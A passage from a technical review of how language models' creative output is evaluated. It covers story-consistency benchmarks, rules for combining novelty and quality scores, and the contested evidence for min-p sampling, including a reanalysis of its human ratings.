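Readers also use ordinary knowledge to make this inference. If a character dies in one chapter and pours tea in the next, readers see a contradiction only because they know that dead people cannot act.

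To build a test, the researchers planted such errors in old fairy tales, myths and other short fiction. A language model divides a story into three acts and picks a moderately important fact from the first. Another model rewrites the story as if that fact were false, and the program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. If the hero is an orphan in the first act, for example, his mother may turn up in the third. Human checkers accepted about 70 percent of the results as real errors. The test has 207 of these stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words.

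Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged whether a story had an error 76 percent of the time, the same as nine English undergraduates who read a sample of 50 stories. The students' mistakes were mostly overlooked details, while the models often flagged errors that were not there, such as when a character was bluffing or an animal talked in a fairy tale. On stories averaging 2,703 words, the best model was right only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Newer models probably do better, but their results on long stories are still far from reliable.

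Ahuja and colleagues then used their best detector on text by other models. It flagged as flawed 31 percent of a set of original fairy tales and at least 45 percent of the summaries that models wrote of them. In one summary, a dragon in a year-long sleep then chased a prince, because the model had left out the scene where his brothers woke him. In another set of tales, the detector flagged 14 percent of the originals and between 27 and 53 percent of the modern retellings. The detector raises false alarms, so these rates are not the true share of flawed stories. It may raise more false alarms for retellings, which put fairy-tale events into a realistic setting.

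### Contradictions in long stories

*Lost in Stories* introduced ConStory-Bench, which has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An LLM judge looks for 19 types of contradiction, such as changed names, impossible timelines and forgotten abilities, and has to quote both of the conflicting passages. The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words:

error density = errors / (words / 10,000)

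Dividing the number of errors by story length makes a large difference. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were about 1,200 words long and GPT-5's about 9,000, so their error densities were 0.71 and 0.11 per 10,000 words.

Some errors appear only in long stories. A geographical fact and its contradiction were, on average, 31 percent of the story's length apart, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. Many experiments on sampling methods use texts of a few hundred words, so even a perfect judge could not detect such an error in them.

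To test the checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 550 of them, and 88 percent of the errors it reported were genuine. Two professional web novelists found 171, but each was paid one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, which leaves less than five minutes per story in an eight-hour day. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the checker is better than novelists at finding errors, and it matters less than the 45 percent of planted errors that the checker missed.

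The judge also affects the result. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, used 100 of the same prompts with newer writing models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a 10,000-word story in one go, the error density was 5.4, almost 50 times GPT-5's figure in the original study. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the difference probably comes from the judge. Error densities can therefore be compared only within the same study.

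Dividing the error count by length also fails for very long stories. Wan and Chen found that the apparent density of errors fell by about 40 percent as stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by a similar amount from 50,000 to 100,000. The drop may not reflect better writing, because a judge cannot list every contradiction in a text that long. They therefore had the judge compare roughly the last 10,000 words with everything before them and report only the errors in that last part.

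The table shows their results for stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote chapter by chapter, with only an outline and a running summary as a record of earlier events. The density in the table includes every contradiction, whereas the figure of 5.4 includes each type only once. The same judge also rated writing quality from 1 to 10 on criteria tailored to each prompt.

| Target length in words | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Writing quality |
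|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 8.95 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.99 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 9.03 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 8.96 |

Contradictions became almost 30 percent more frequent while the quality rating stayed the same. A general quality score from an LLM judge can therefore miss a clear loss of consistency, so studies of consistency should test for it separately.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their contradiction checker cannot distinguish mistakes from deliberate contradictions, such as a surprise ending that overturns what the reader believed. The checker may therefore penalize the kind of twist that readers on Reddit tended to reward.

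## How do benchmarks combine novelty and coherence?

When one model writes more varied text and another writes better text, separate scores for diversity and quality don't show which model is better overall. Benchmark designers therefore use a rule to combine the two scores, and the choice of rule can determine which model ranks higher.

Suppose two systems each give three answers to a prompt, and a judge rates every answer from 1 to 10. System A gives the same answer three times, rated 9 each time. System B gives three different answers, each rated 4. For the two means in the table, quality is the rating divided by 10, and variety is the number of different answers divided by three.

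| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of quality and variety | 0.62 | 0.70 | B |
| Harmonic mean of quality and variety | 0.49 | 0.57 | B |
| Discounted sum, patience 0.8 | 3.69 | 4.00 | B |
| Discounted sum, patience 0.5 | 5.14 | 4.00 | A |
| Different answers worth at least 5 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Different answers worth at least 3 | 1 | 3 | B |
| Answers before the first repeat or incoherent answer | 1 | 3 | B |

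Both verdicts are reasonable. Someone who reads only one answer should prefer A, while someone looking for material to improve may well prefer B.

### Keeping the two apart

Researchers can avoid deciding how to weight quality against diversity by measuring each model at many temperatures and comparing the full quality-diversity curves. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) proposed this when many groups were training text generators as generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network writes text and a second tries to tell it from real text. These groups hoped to generate better sentences than ordinary language models did.

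Most benchmarks reported only quality. In one standard test, a fixed network called the oracle generated the training text and then scored new sentences by how improbable they were under its distribution, so lower scores were better. Four published generative adversarial networks (GANs) scored between 6.91 and 8.74, while an ordinary language model scored 9.40 at temperature T = 1. Lowering the temperature improved the ordinary model's score to 5.50 at T = 0.4 and 4.58 at T = 0.001. At T = 0.001, it scored better than all four GANs even though its output had almost no variety.

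Caccia and colleagues sampled from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. The ordinary models matched or beat the GANs along the whole curve.

A curve still depends on the metrics chosen for its axes. *Training language GANs from scratch* (2019) applied the same method to a new GAN. The GAN scored slightly better than an ordinary model on a metric that compares embeddings of generated and real text, but the ordinary model looked more diverse on a pair of scores computed with language models. Two curves can also cross, in which case neither model is better overall. The method also requires adjusting the temperature, which the newest commercial models don't allow.

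Benchmarks can also report novelty and quality as separate scores. Tan and colleagues do this, and they instruct their novelty judge to ignore whether an answer is feasible or safe so that quality does not affect the novelty score.

### Averages

Leaderboards need one number per model, and an average is the simplest way to get it. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, use the harmonic mean of a text's originality o and quality q, both between 0 and 1:

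score = 2 · o · q / (o + q)

One combined score is the harmonic mean of originality (o) and quality (q). Originality is the share of a text's n-grams that don't appear in the model's training data, and an LLM judge rates quality. The harmonic mean gives most weight to the lower number, so a meaningless but entirely original text (o = 1, q = 0) scores 0, whereas the arithmetic mean would give it 0.5.

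These benchmarks also score each text before averaging over texts, which can change the result. Suppose a model writes one original but worthless text (originality 1, quality 0) and one good but copied text (originality 0, quality 1). Its average originality and quality are both 0.5, so the harmonic mean of the averages is 0.5. But neither text is both original and good, so each text scores 0 and the model's average score is 0.

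With OLMo 7B, this score first rose and then fell as the temperature increased from 0.5 to 2.0. The best temperature differed among story endings, lines of poetry and practical problems. Post-training improved both quality and originality. For lines of poetry, quality rose from 0.394 to 0.617 and originality from 0.413 to 0.705, although this compares only one pair of models.

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader suite that uses the arithmetic mean. It tests 17 models on eight tasks, including finding unusual uses for a bottle, writing short stories with required words, and solving programming problems without the usual technique. Each of its 17 metrics is assigned to quality, novelty or diversity. It rescales the metrics to between 0 and 1, averages them within each dimension, and then averages the three dimensions. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest overall score.

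| Model | Overall | Quality | Novelty | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.695 | 0.749 | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.665 | 0.677 | 0.575 | 0.742 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 0.618 | 0.582 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.549 | 0.526 | 0.490 | 0.632 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.423 | 0.268 | 0.393 | 0.607 |

These models differ far more in quality than in diversity. Mistral 7B has about half the quality score of Qwen2.5 72B but nearly the same diversity.

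An arithmetic mean lets a model make up for bad writing with variety. A program that scored 0 for quality and 1 for both novelty and diversity would get 0.667 overall, ahead of every model except DeepSeek-V3. Random text would not do as well in practice, because one of the novelty metrics counts only correct solutions to mathematics problems. Hou and colleagues offer the overall score only as a convenience and recommend choosing the dimension that suits the purpose. The suite has no tasks in scientific discovery or design. Some of its diversity metrics, such as the distance between ten nouns in one list, measure variety within a single answer rather than between answers.

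### A discounted sum

*NoveltyBench* combines the two scores with a model of an impatient user. After each answer, the user asks for another with probability p, the patience, and otherwise stops. An answer equivalent to an earlier one is worth nothing. Zhang and colleagues define the value of k answers as

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) · Σ p^(i−1) · new_i · u_i

where u_i is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10, and new_i is 1 if the answer starts a new class of meaning and 0 if it does not. The fraction in front makes the weights add up to 1. A reward model supplies the quality ratings, which Zhang and colleagues calibrated against GPT-4's scores on another benchmark.

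Zhang and colleagues set the patience to 0.8. With three answers, the weights are then 0.410, 0.328 and 0.262. System A's first answer scores 0.410 × 9 = 3.69, and its two copies score nothing. All three of system B's answers count, so its total is 4.00. The two systems tie at a patience of about 0.72, and A scores higher at any lower value. Zhang and colleagues also varied the patience for real models. Within a family, the larger models scored higher when only the first answer counted, but their scores fell faster as patience increased.

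The benchmark uses ten answers per prompt, which gives the first a weight of only 0.224. A model that repeated one perfect answer ten times would therefore score 2.24 out of 10, while a model that gave ten different answers worth 3 each would score 3.00. Even so, Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers but ranks fifteenth of the 20 models on utility. Gemma 2 2B ranks first, with 4.63.

A weak answer never lowers the total, because the lowest rating is 1 and every new class adds something. The formula also doesn't measure how different the classes are. If a model improves on an idea in a later answer, the total doesn't change, because only the first answer in each class counts.

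### A quality gate

A quality gate is a minimum quality that an output must reach before its novelty or diversity counts. Quality above the minimum makes no difference. In the opening example, a gate at 5 leaves system A with one valid answer and system B with none, although B has the higher utility. Lowering the gate to 3 reverses the ranking, so the result depends on a threshold that is often hard to justify.

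The Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT) adds a gate to an older psychological test, the Divergent Association Task (DAT). The DAT asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible and scores the average embedding distance between the first seven valid ones. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) found that nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database outscored every language model tested, at every temperature. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), a simple algorithm that keeps picking distant words averages 94.1, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models.

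In the CDAT, the ten nouns must also relate to a cue word. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a list that included "harmony", "coalition" and "fragmentation". Nakajima and colleagues gave 539 cues to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They scored novelty as in the DAT, and appropriateness by each noun's similarity to the cue. To pass the appropriateness threshold, a model's average score had to be significantly higher than that of random nouns (p < 0.001).

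All 15 models passed, so the final ranking depends on novelty alone. Smaller, faster models generally scored highest, while larger ones chose words closer to the cue. Both kinds appear on the Pareto frontier of novelty and appropriateness, so the high-scoring small models gained novelty by using less relevant words.

The gate is very easy to pass because it tests for statistical significance rather than a useful level of relevance. With about 500 lists on each side, a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation is enough. At T = 1, the model closest to random, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was still about 2.5 standard deviations above random. A model whose lists each contained one noun as relevant as Gemini's and six random ones would be about a third of a standard deviation above random, so it would pass with novelty close to that of random words. The gate also applies to a model's average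 rather than to each list, so good lists can offset bad ones.

A stricter gate might not favor the large models. Nakajima and colleagues had 11 people do the task for 70 of the cues, and many of the large models stayed closer to the cue than these people did. The small models' novelty was closer to the human level. But the group was small and highly educated, and when two people answered the same cue, their novelty scores agreed no better than chance.

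The choice of embedding also affects how the models rank. Three of the four embeddings that Nakajima and colleagues tried gave similar rankings, but the ranking from the fourth, BERT, had no significant correlation with the others.

### A stopping rule

Another approach is to keep asking for ideas until the model fails. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, did this with 155 open-ended questions in six sciences, such as how to deliver gene-editing tools into particular cells. The model sees all its earlier ideas and must add a new one. A program computes each idea's novelty as

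novelty = 1 − highest cosine similarity to any earlier idea

and an LLM judge separately compares the idea with earlier ones and rates its coherence from 0 to 100. The test stops when novelty falls below 0.15 or coherence below 15, and the score is the number of ideas up to that point.

Mathur and colleagues tested 30 versions of 19 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first with extended thinking, averaging 31 to 35 ideas per question, compared with about 18 without it. OpenAI's o3 averaged about 25 and GPT-4o about 10.

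These gaps may exaggerate the underlying differences, because a single failure ends the run. If every idea had the same chance of passing, an average of 18 ideas would correspond to a 94.7 percent chance and an average of 33 to a 97.1 percent chance. The chance probably falls as the list grows, but small gains in reliability still lead to much longer lists.

The stopping rule may also explain part of the paper's main finding, that stronger models are "jagged", producing many ideas on some questions and few on others. If each idea has the same chance of passing, the standard deviation of the count is about as large as its average. A model that averages 33 ideas would therefore show a much wider spread than one that averages 10, even if it were equally good at every question. Chance alone does not account for the differences between scientific fields, because each model's average in a field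 covers many questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics.

The best result came from having five models each propose the next idea and another model choose one of the proposals. This fits the same explanation, because having five options makes a failure less likely at each step.

A coherence threshold of 15 out of 100 excludes little more than nonsense, and an idea rated 20 counts as much as one rated 95. Nobody checked whether the proposed experiments would work. Because the model can see its earlier ideas, the test also measures how well it avoids repeating itself within one conversation, which is a different skill from giving varied answers in separate conversations.

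### Novelty alone and quality alone

*AlienBench* counts how many of ten features set an imagined creature apart from Earth animals, but it does not measure quality. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen collected 30 descriptions per model for each of six prompts and used three LLM judges, whose ratings agreed closely. The researchers also gave the plain prompt to 100 people.

| | All six prompts | Plain prompt | Prompt to be as different as possible | Departures per 100 tokens |
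|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 6.55 | 6.88 | 8.74 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 5.42 | 4.56 | 9.31 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.14 | 4.26 | 9.82 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.97 | 3.18 | 9.87 | 0.09 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.28 | 2.16 | 8.82 | 0.30 |
| People | | 1.93 | | |

The third column shows scores for a prompt that asked for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth. Every model scored at least 8.68 on this prompt, and Ministral, the overall leader, ranked ninth of ten. The overall score therefore depends more on how far a model departs from the familiar without being asked than on how far it can.

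Longer descriptions can also score higher, because any feature a description leaves out counts as Earth-like. This probably explains part of the gap between models and people, who had reason to be brief because they were paid a small fixed fee. The ranking of the models also changed somewhat when Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen reworded the prompts, with a median rank correlation of 0.75 between wordings. A creature can score highly even if the model took it from a science fiction novel.

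Wang and colleagues define creativity as novelty × quality. In practice, they score a model by the average quality of its answers to the most novel prompts in an existing benchmark, such as the top 25 percent. A prompt counts as novel if both it and the answers to it have high n-gram novelty relative to the Pile.

The novelty of the answers is an average over all the models tested, so that every model faces the same prompts. A model's own novelty therefore barely affects its score, and a conventional answer to a strange prompt can get full marks if it does well enough on the quality measure.

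Wang and colleagues tested 26 models with downloadable weights on 15 benchmarks and compared the rankings with readers' votes on creative writing at LM Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They also sorted the prompts of one creative writing benchmark into five groups by novelty. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the readers ranged from 0.06 to 0.15 in the three least novel groups and was 0.39 and 0.33 in the two most novel. Rankings on more novel prompts therefore seem to predict readers' preferences better than rankings on less novel ones.

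But the pattern was similar for science questions from GPQA, where agreement was 0.10 to 0.18 in the less novel groups and 0.40 and 0.22 in the others. These questions leave little room for creative writing, so performance on the unusual prompts may reflect general capability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that LM Arena's creative writing ranking closely follows its overall ranking, and they do not claim to separate creativity from capability.

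They also used the score to compare ways of making small models more creative, and the ranking again depends on how quality and novelty are combined. Min-p sampling was the only method of the ten to raise quality on the most novel prompts, by 17.7 percent, but it lowered the overall novelty of the answers by 16.3 percent. Multiplying overall quality by overall novelty, roughly following their definition, gives 0.211 for min-p and 0.226 for the unmodified models. A prompting technique called Convergent-Divergent Thinking has the highest product, 0.249, although it lowered quality on the novel prompts by 6.9 percent. A product of averages is only a rough substitute for the average product over individual answers, but it shows that a small change in the combination rule can change the ranking.

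### Do the rankings agree?

Small models scored highest on *AlienBench* and the discounted sum and did well on the CDAT, while large models scored highest on *CreativityPrism*. These results don't directly contradict one another because the benchmarks tested different models, but Schapiro and colleagues found a similar split when they compared benchmarks on shared models. They correlated scores on each benchmark with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

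| Benchmark | What it scores | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| LM Arena creative writing | Readers' choices between answers | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench creative writing | An LLM judge's choices between answers | 0.77 |
| Kombine | New concepts made from unrelated ones | 0.61 |
| Mazur creative writing | Stories with required elements | 0.47 |
| *NoveltyBench* | Discounted sum over repeated answers | −0.32 |
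| Hivemind | Distance between repeated answers | −0.59 |

Generally capable models tend to do better on benchmarks that judge one answer at a time, while weaker models tend to do better on those that compare repeated answers. The science test with the stopping rule is an exception: reasoning models did best on it. They could see their earlier answers and work out how to avoid them.

None of the word-association tests that Schapiro and colleagues examined, including the DAT and the CDAT, significantly predicted how varied a model's answers to open-ended prompts would be. The top scorer on the DAT, GPT-5.4, shows why. Each of its lists contained very different words, but 39 of its 40 lists included "quasar".

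Results from two large benchmark suites seem to conflict on whether creativity is a single ability. In *CreativityPrism*, doing well on one task or dimension rarely carried over to others, and some novelty metrics correlated negatively with each other. Hou and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to the metrics comparing output with different references, such as existing text in one task and known solutions in another. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of text tasks in six areas, from brainstorming to humor, and found that a single factor explained 81.5 percent of the variation in the models' scores across the areas.

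Averaging can reconcile most of this. Hou and colleagues correlated individual metrics, whereas Beaty and colleagues first averaged about eleven datasets in each area. Suppose that any two datasets correlate at only 0.3. The peculiarities of each largely cancel out in an average of eleven, so two such averages correlate at

11 × 0.3 / (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 0.83

With six averages that correlate this strongly, a single factor explains about 85 percent of the variation, close to the published figure. A general factor can therefore exist even when any two tests agree only weakly. The factor helps predict a model's average over many creative tasks, but it predicts the model's rank on a particular task poorly. It is related to general knowledge and reasoning, although Beaty and colleagues found it separable from both. Telling models to "be creative" raised their scores far more than turning on reasoning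 did, which supports the view that the suite measures more than problem-solving.

Even if benchmarks agreed with one another, human readers might rate the same texts differently. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven automatic metrics with human ratings of short stories on eleven criteria and found no positive correlation above 0.29. The Creativity Index had almost no correlation with the human ratings of creativity. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found that LLM judges gave consistent verdicts in only 40 percent of cases when they evaluated the same text three times.

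## Do newer sampling methods give a better tradeoff?

There is good evidence that min-p and top-H are more robust to high temperatures than older sampling methods, but much less evidence that they improve the tradeoff between quality and diversity. If top-p produces nonsense at T = 2 and min-p doesn't, min-p is more robust, but a top-p user can get readable text again by lowering the temperature. Min-p moves the Pareto frontier outwards only if it produces better text than top-p does at its best settings, or equally good text with more variety.

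### The case for min-p

The min-p paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and was selected for an oral presentation. Much of its evidence comes from exam questions. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a small model with downloadable weights, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA) at five temperatures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with plain sampling, top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1.

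| Temperature | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, plain | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 26.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 24.6 |

The most striking result is on GSM8K at T = 1.5, where min-p scored 18.42 percent and top-p scored 0.68 percent. The GPQA scores are harder to interpret because Mistral 7B scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing even at low temperatures. A GPQA score near zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers, and min-p's 26.3 percent at T = 2 mainly shows that the model could still pick one of the four options.

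Min-p has no clear advantage when the methods are compared at their best scores. With the usual settings and temperatures up to 0.5, the best GSM8K score was 40.0 percent for top-p and 40.3 percent for min-p, a difference of four questions out of 1,319. Greedy decoding scored 39.4 percent. Stricter min-p settings reached 44.1 percent and the best combination of top-p and top-k reached 41.8 percent, but each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Mistral Large, a model with 123 billion parameters, got its highest GPQA score, 40.2 percent, with top-p at T = 0.5. At T = 3, min-p led top-p by 22.8 to 2.0 percent, but that temperature is a poor choice when correct answers matter.

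Nguyen and colleagues also tested creative writing. A small model, OpenChat 3.5, answered about 700 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one from plain sampling at T = 1. Min-p at T = 1.5 won 56.5 percent of these comparisons, the best of 39 results in the paper's appendix, but a second run with a different random seed won only 52.9 percent. The best top-p setting won 51.3 percent. These figures all have a margin of error of about 3.7 points. After a correction for length, the second min-p run scored 53.8 percent, slightly below the best top-p setting at 54.7 percent.

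One baseline figure is also doubtful. In the paper's main results, plain sampling has a win rate of 53.2 percent at T = 1.5, but in the appendix, top-p at 0.9 has a win rate of only 2.1 percent at the same temperature. Top-p only removes unlikely tokens, so it should not do so much worse than plain sampling.

The paper's most direct test of the tradeoff compared min-p and top-p on GSM8K, using 20 settings of each. It measured accuracy by majority vote over several Mistral 7B solutions to each problem, and diversity by the spread of the correct solutions' embeddings. Min-p generally had higher accuracy for a given diversity. Comparing accuracy at equal diversity is the right approach, but the top-p settings produced similar results, so there is little evidence of how top-p performs at other levels of diversity. The diversity of solutions to school mathematics problems may also have little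 to do with the diversity of stories.

Finally, Nguyen and colleagues asked people to rate stories that Llama 3 70B wrote from the prompt "Write me a creative story?" The model ran at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, with a strict and a loose setting of each truncation method. Fifty-four people who passed attention checks read three short samples per condition and rated their quality and diversity from 1 to 10. The paper reported that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p and that the difference was statistically significant.

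### What the ratings showed

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) checked this claim against the raw data. The readers had also rated plain sampling, but the paper by Nguyen and colleagues didn't mention this and left out those scores, which made up one third of the ratings. Nguyen and colleagues later added them.

Another problem was that the significance test pooled all the conditions, including the strict top-p setting of 0.1, whose stories hardly varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the loose settings separately (top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.05), because min-p is promoted mainly for giving high diversity without a loss of quality. The table shows min-p's lead in rating points, with the one-sided p-value in brackets.

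| Temperature | Quality, over plain | Quality, over top-p | Diversity, over plain | Diversity, over top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 (0.370) | 0.35 (0.023) | 0.08 (0.378) | 0.70 (0.006) |
| 2 | 0.13 (0.260) | 0.23 (0.121) | 0.39 (0.034) | 0.30 (0.078) |
| 3 | 0.74 (0.001) | 0.46 (0.025) | 0.23 (0.201) | 0.17 (0.195) |

Five of the 12 tests are significant at the usual 5 percent level. But the more tests researchers run, the more likely they are to get a significant result by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0042 here. At that threshold, only min-p's quality lead over plain sampling at T = 3 is still significant.

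This correction is strict, and a nonsignificant result does not show that two methods are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, which suggests that readers slightly preferred these particular min-p stories. But the comparisons are not independent, because each min-p average appears in two of them.

It is less clear that readers would prefer other min-p stories. Everyone read the same three samples per condition, so the p-values reflect differences between readers but not chance variation in the stories the model wrote. Plain sampling gives an idea of the size of that variation because it has no strict or loose setting, so the survey in effect tested it twice at each temperature. At T = 1, its quality ratings were 7.55 and 7.96, and its diversity ratings were 7.08 and 7.66. These differences are larger than most of min-p's leads.

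The readers' comments are also inconclusive. Nguyen and colleagues took them as support for min-p. When Schaeffer and colleagues classified the same comments, they found that more readers preferred plain sampling than min-p, and only slightly more preferred min-p than top-p.

### The reply and a new survey

Nguyen and colleagues accepted some of the criticism and withdrew their claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, explaining that their search had returned many false positives. They now note that several popular programs offer min-p, which shows that it is available but not how many people use it. Schaeffer (2026) objects that the conference left the review scores and the oral presentation unchanged after the retraction, although reviewers had cited the 54,000 figure as evidence of impact.

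Nguyen and colleagues argue that methods should be compared at fixed temperatures because people usually pick a temperature and keep it. This is a fair defense of robustness as a practical benefit, since a method that still works when someone sets the temperature too high is useful even if a careful user could do equally well without it.

They also ran a new survey with more common top-p settings, instructions to penalize incoherence, and one complete story per condition instead of three short samples. In the original survey, readers had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a passage containing the words "water cascader down massive cavern". The table shows the new quality ratings.

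| Temperature and setting | Plain | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strict | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 |
| 1, loose | 7.20 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| 2, strict | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 |
| 2, loose | 1.30 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 3, strict | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 |
| 3, loose | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

Min-p is clearly more robust here, because its output stayed readable in two conditions where output from top-p and plain sampling did not. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p's ratings were lower in those conditions than at T = 1, where it was only 0.13 or 0.14 points ahead of plain sampling. So someone who wants the best story has no reason to choose the conditions where min-p has a large lead.

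The paper gives min-p a diversity rating of 7.80 at T = 2 with the loose setting, the highest in the survey, which could justify the lower quality. But Schaeffer and colleagues calculated 5.80 from the published data. If they are right, that setting is worse than min-p at T = 1 on both quality and diversity. In either case, it is unclear what the diversity rating means, because readers saw only one story per condition and couldn't compare it with others from the same condition.

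Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two surveys mainly to software. They say the Hugging Face library used in the original survey applied temperature after truncation, the reverse of its usual order. This cannot explain the largest change, the fall in plain sampling's quality rating at T = 2 from about 7.8 to 1.0, because plain sampling has no truncation step. A more likely cause is the library's default setting at the time, which kept only the 50 most probable tokens. If nobody had switched this off, the "plain" stories in the original survey were really top-k stories.

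### Equal chances to find a good setting

Comparisons of sampling methods can also mislead if one method is tested at more settings than another. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the creative writing test tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. The 3.7-point margin of error corresponds to a standard error of about 1.9 points. If a method has ten equally good settings, its best measured score will be about 2.9 points too high on average through luck alone, an advantage that a method tested at only one setting doesn't get.

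They also found that the paper had reported the higher of two scores for min-p at T = 1 and the lower of two for top-p. The complaint is correct, but the two top-p scores differ by only 0.36 points, and the current version of the paper reports the higher one.

The project had begun with a similar suspicion. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schaeffer (2025) describes a Stanford doctoral student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that all the methods were about equally good and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

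To compare the methods with equal tuning, Schaeffer and colleagues ran GSM8K on nine models, each before and after post-training. They tested plain sampling, top-k, top-p and min-p at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings for each truncation method and three random seeds. This and a related rerun took about 6,000 hours on A100 GPUs. They then picked between 1 and 100 settings at random, using the same number for each method, and recorded each method's best score. They repeated this 150 times to estimate how well each method would do with a given amount of tuning.

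The choice of method made little difference for 15 of the 18 model versions, and top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts used a format meant only for Llama models. With the standard format, min-p did better for the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the other results hardly changed.

This is strong evidence against the claim that min-p gives higher accuracy in general. It is weaker evidence about the tradeoff, because the experiment didn't measure diversity. A tie was also likely, because all four methods are identical at T = 0, where they always choose the most probable token, and mathematics scores tend to be highest at low temperatures. When many settings are tried for each method, the best one can be greedy decoding or something close to it for all four.

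### Robust or just strict?

Results in the paper's appendix suggest that part of min-p's advantage at high temperatures may come from being stricter than the top-p settings it was compared with. At T = 2, min-p at 0.1 scored 6.2 percent on GSM8K with Mistral 7B, while top-p at 0.5 combined with top-k at 10 scored 30.4 percent. Tightening min-p to 0.3 raised its score to 30.8 percent. At T = 3, the top-p and top-k combination scored 12.5 percent and min-p at 0.3 scored 13.3 percent.

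A stricter min-p setting brings accuracy back to the level of greedy decoding but removes variety. The table combines the accuracy at T = 3 with the earlier example of a story that breaks off after "The battle that ensued". The word counts use the earlier cutoff rule, which cubes the min-p setting at T = 3.

| Min-p setting at T = 3 | GSM8K accuracy, percent | Words allowed in the battle sentence |
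|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0 | up to about 30 |
| 0.3 | 13.3 | 5 to 8 |
| 0.5 | 32.4 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 40.4 | 1 |

The story example comes from a different test, so the columns don't describe the same outputs. But min-p at 0.7 probably solves mathematics problems at T = 3 because it seldom leaves the model many tokens to choose from. A method may therefore stay accurate at a high temperature without keeping any variety.

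Other researchers have confirmed that min-p is more robust than top-p when both use their usual settings. Nguyen and colleagues report that the developers of Top-nσ reproduced the result on exam questions. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found the same when they used min-p as a baseline for top-H. On GSM8K at T = 2, min-p scored 60.9 percent with Phi-3-Mini and 49.4 percent with Qwen2.5 3B, compared with 7.7 and 9.1 percent for top-p. However, *Min-k Sampling* lists min-p alongside top-k and top-p as extremely sensitive to temperature.

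The best independent evidence that min-p improves creative writing, rather than only preventing a collapse, comes from the developer Ilya Gusev. In Gusev's test on the EQ-Bench creative writing benchmark, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, min-p at T = 1.5 scored 62, while a baseline at T = 1 scored 51.5. The gap is large, but the test used only one baseline, at an ordinary setting, so we don't know what a tuned older method would have scored.

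### Top-H by the same standards

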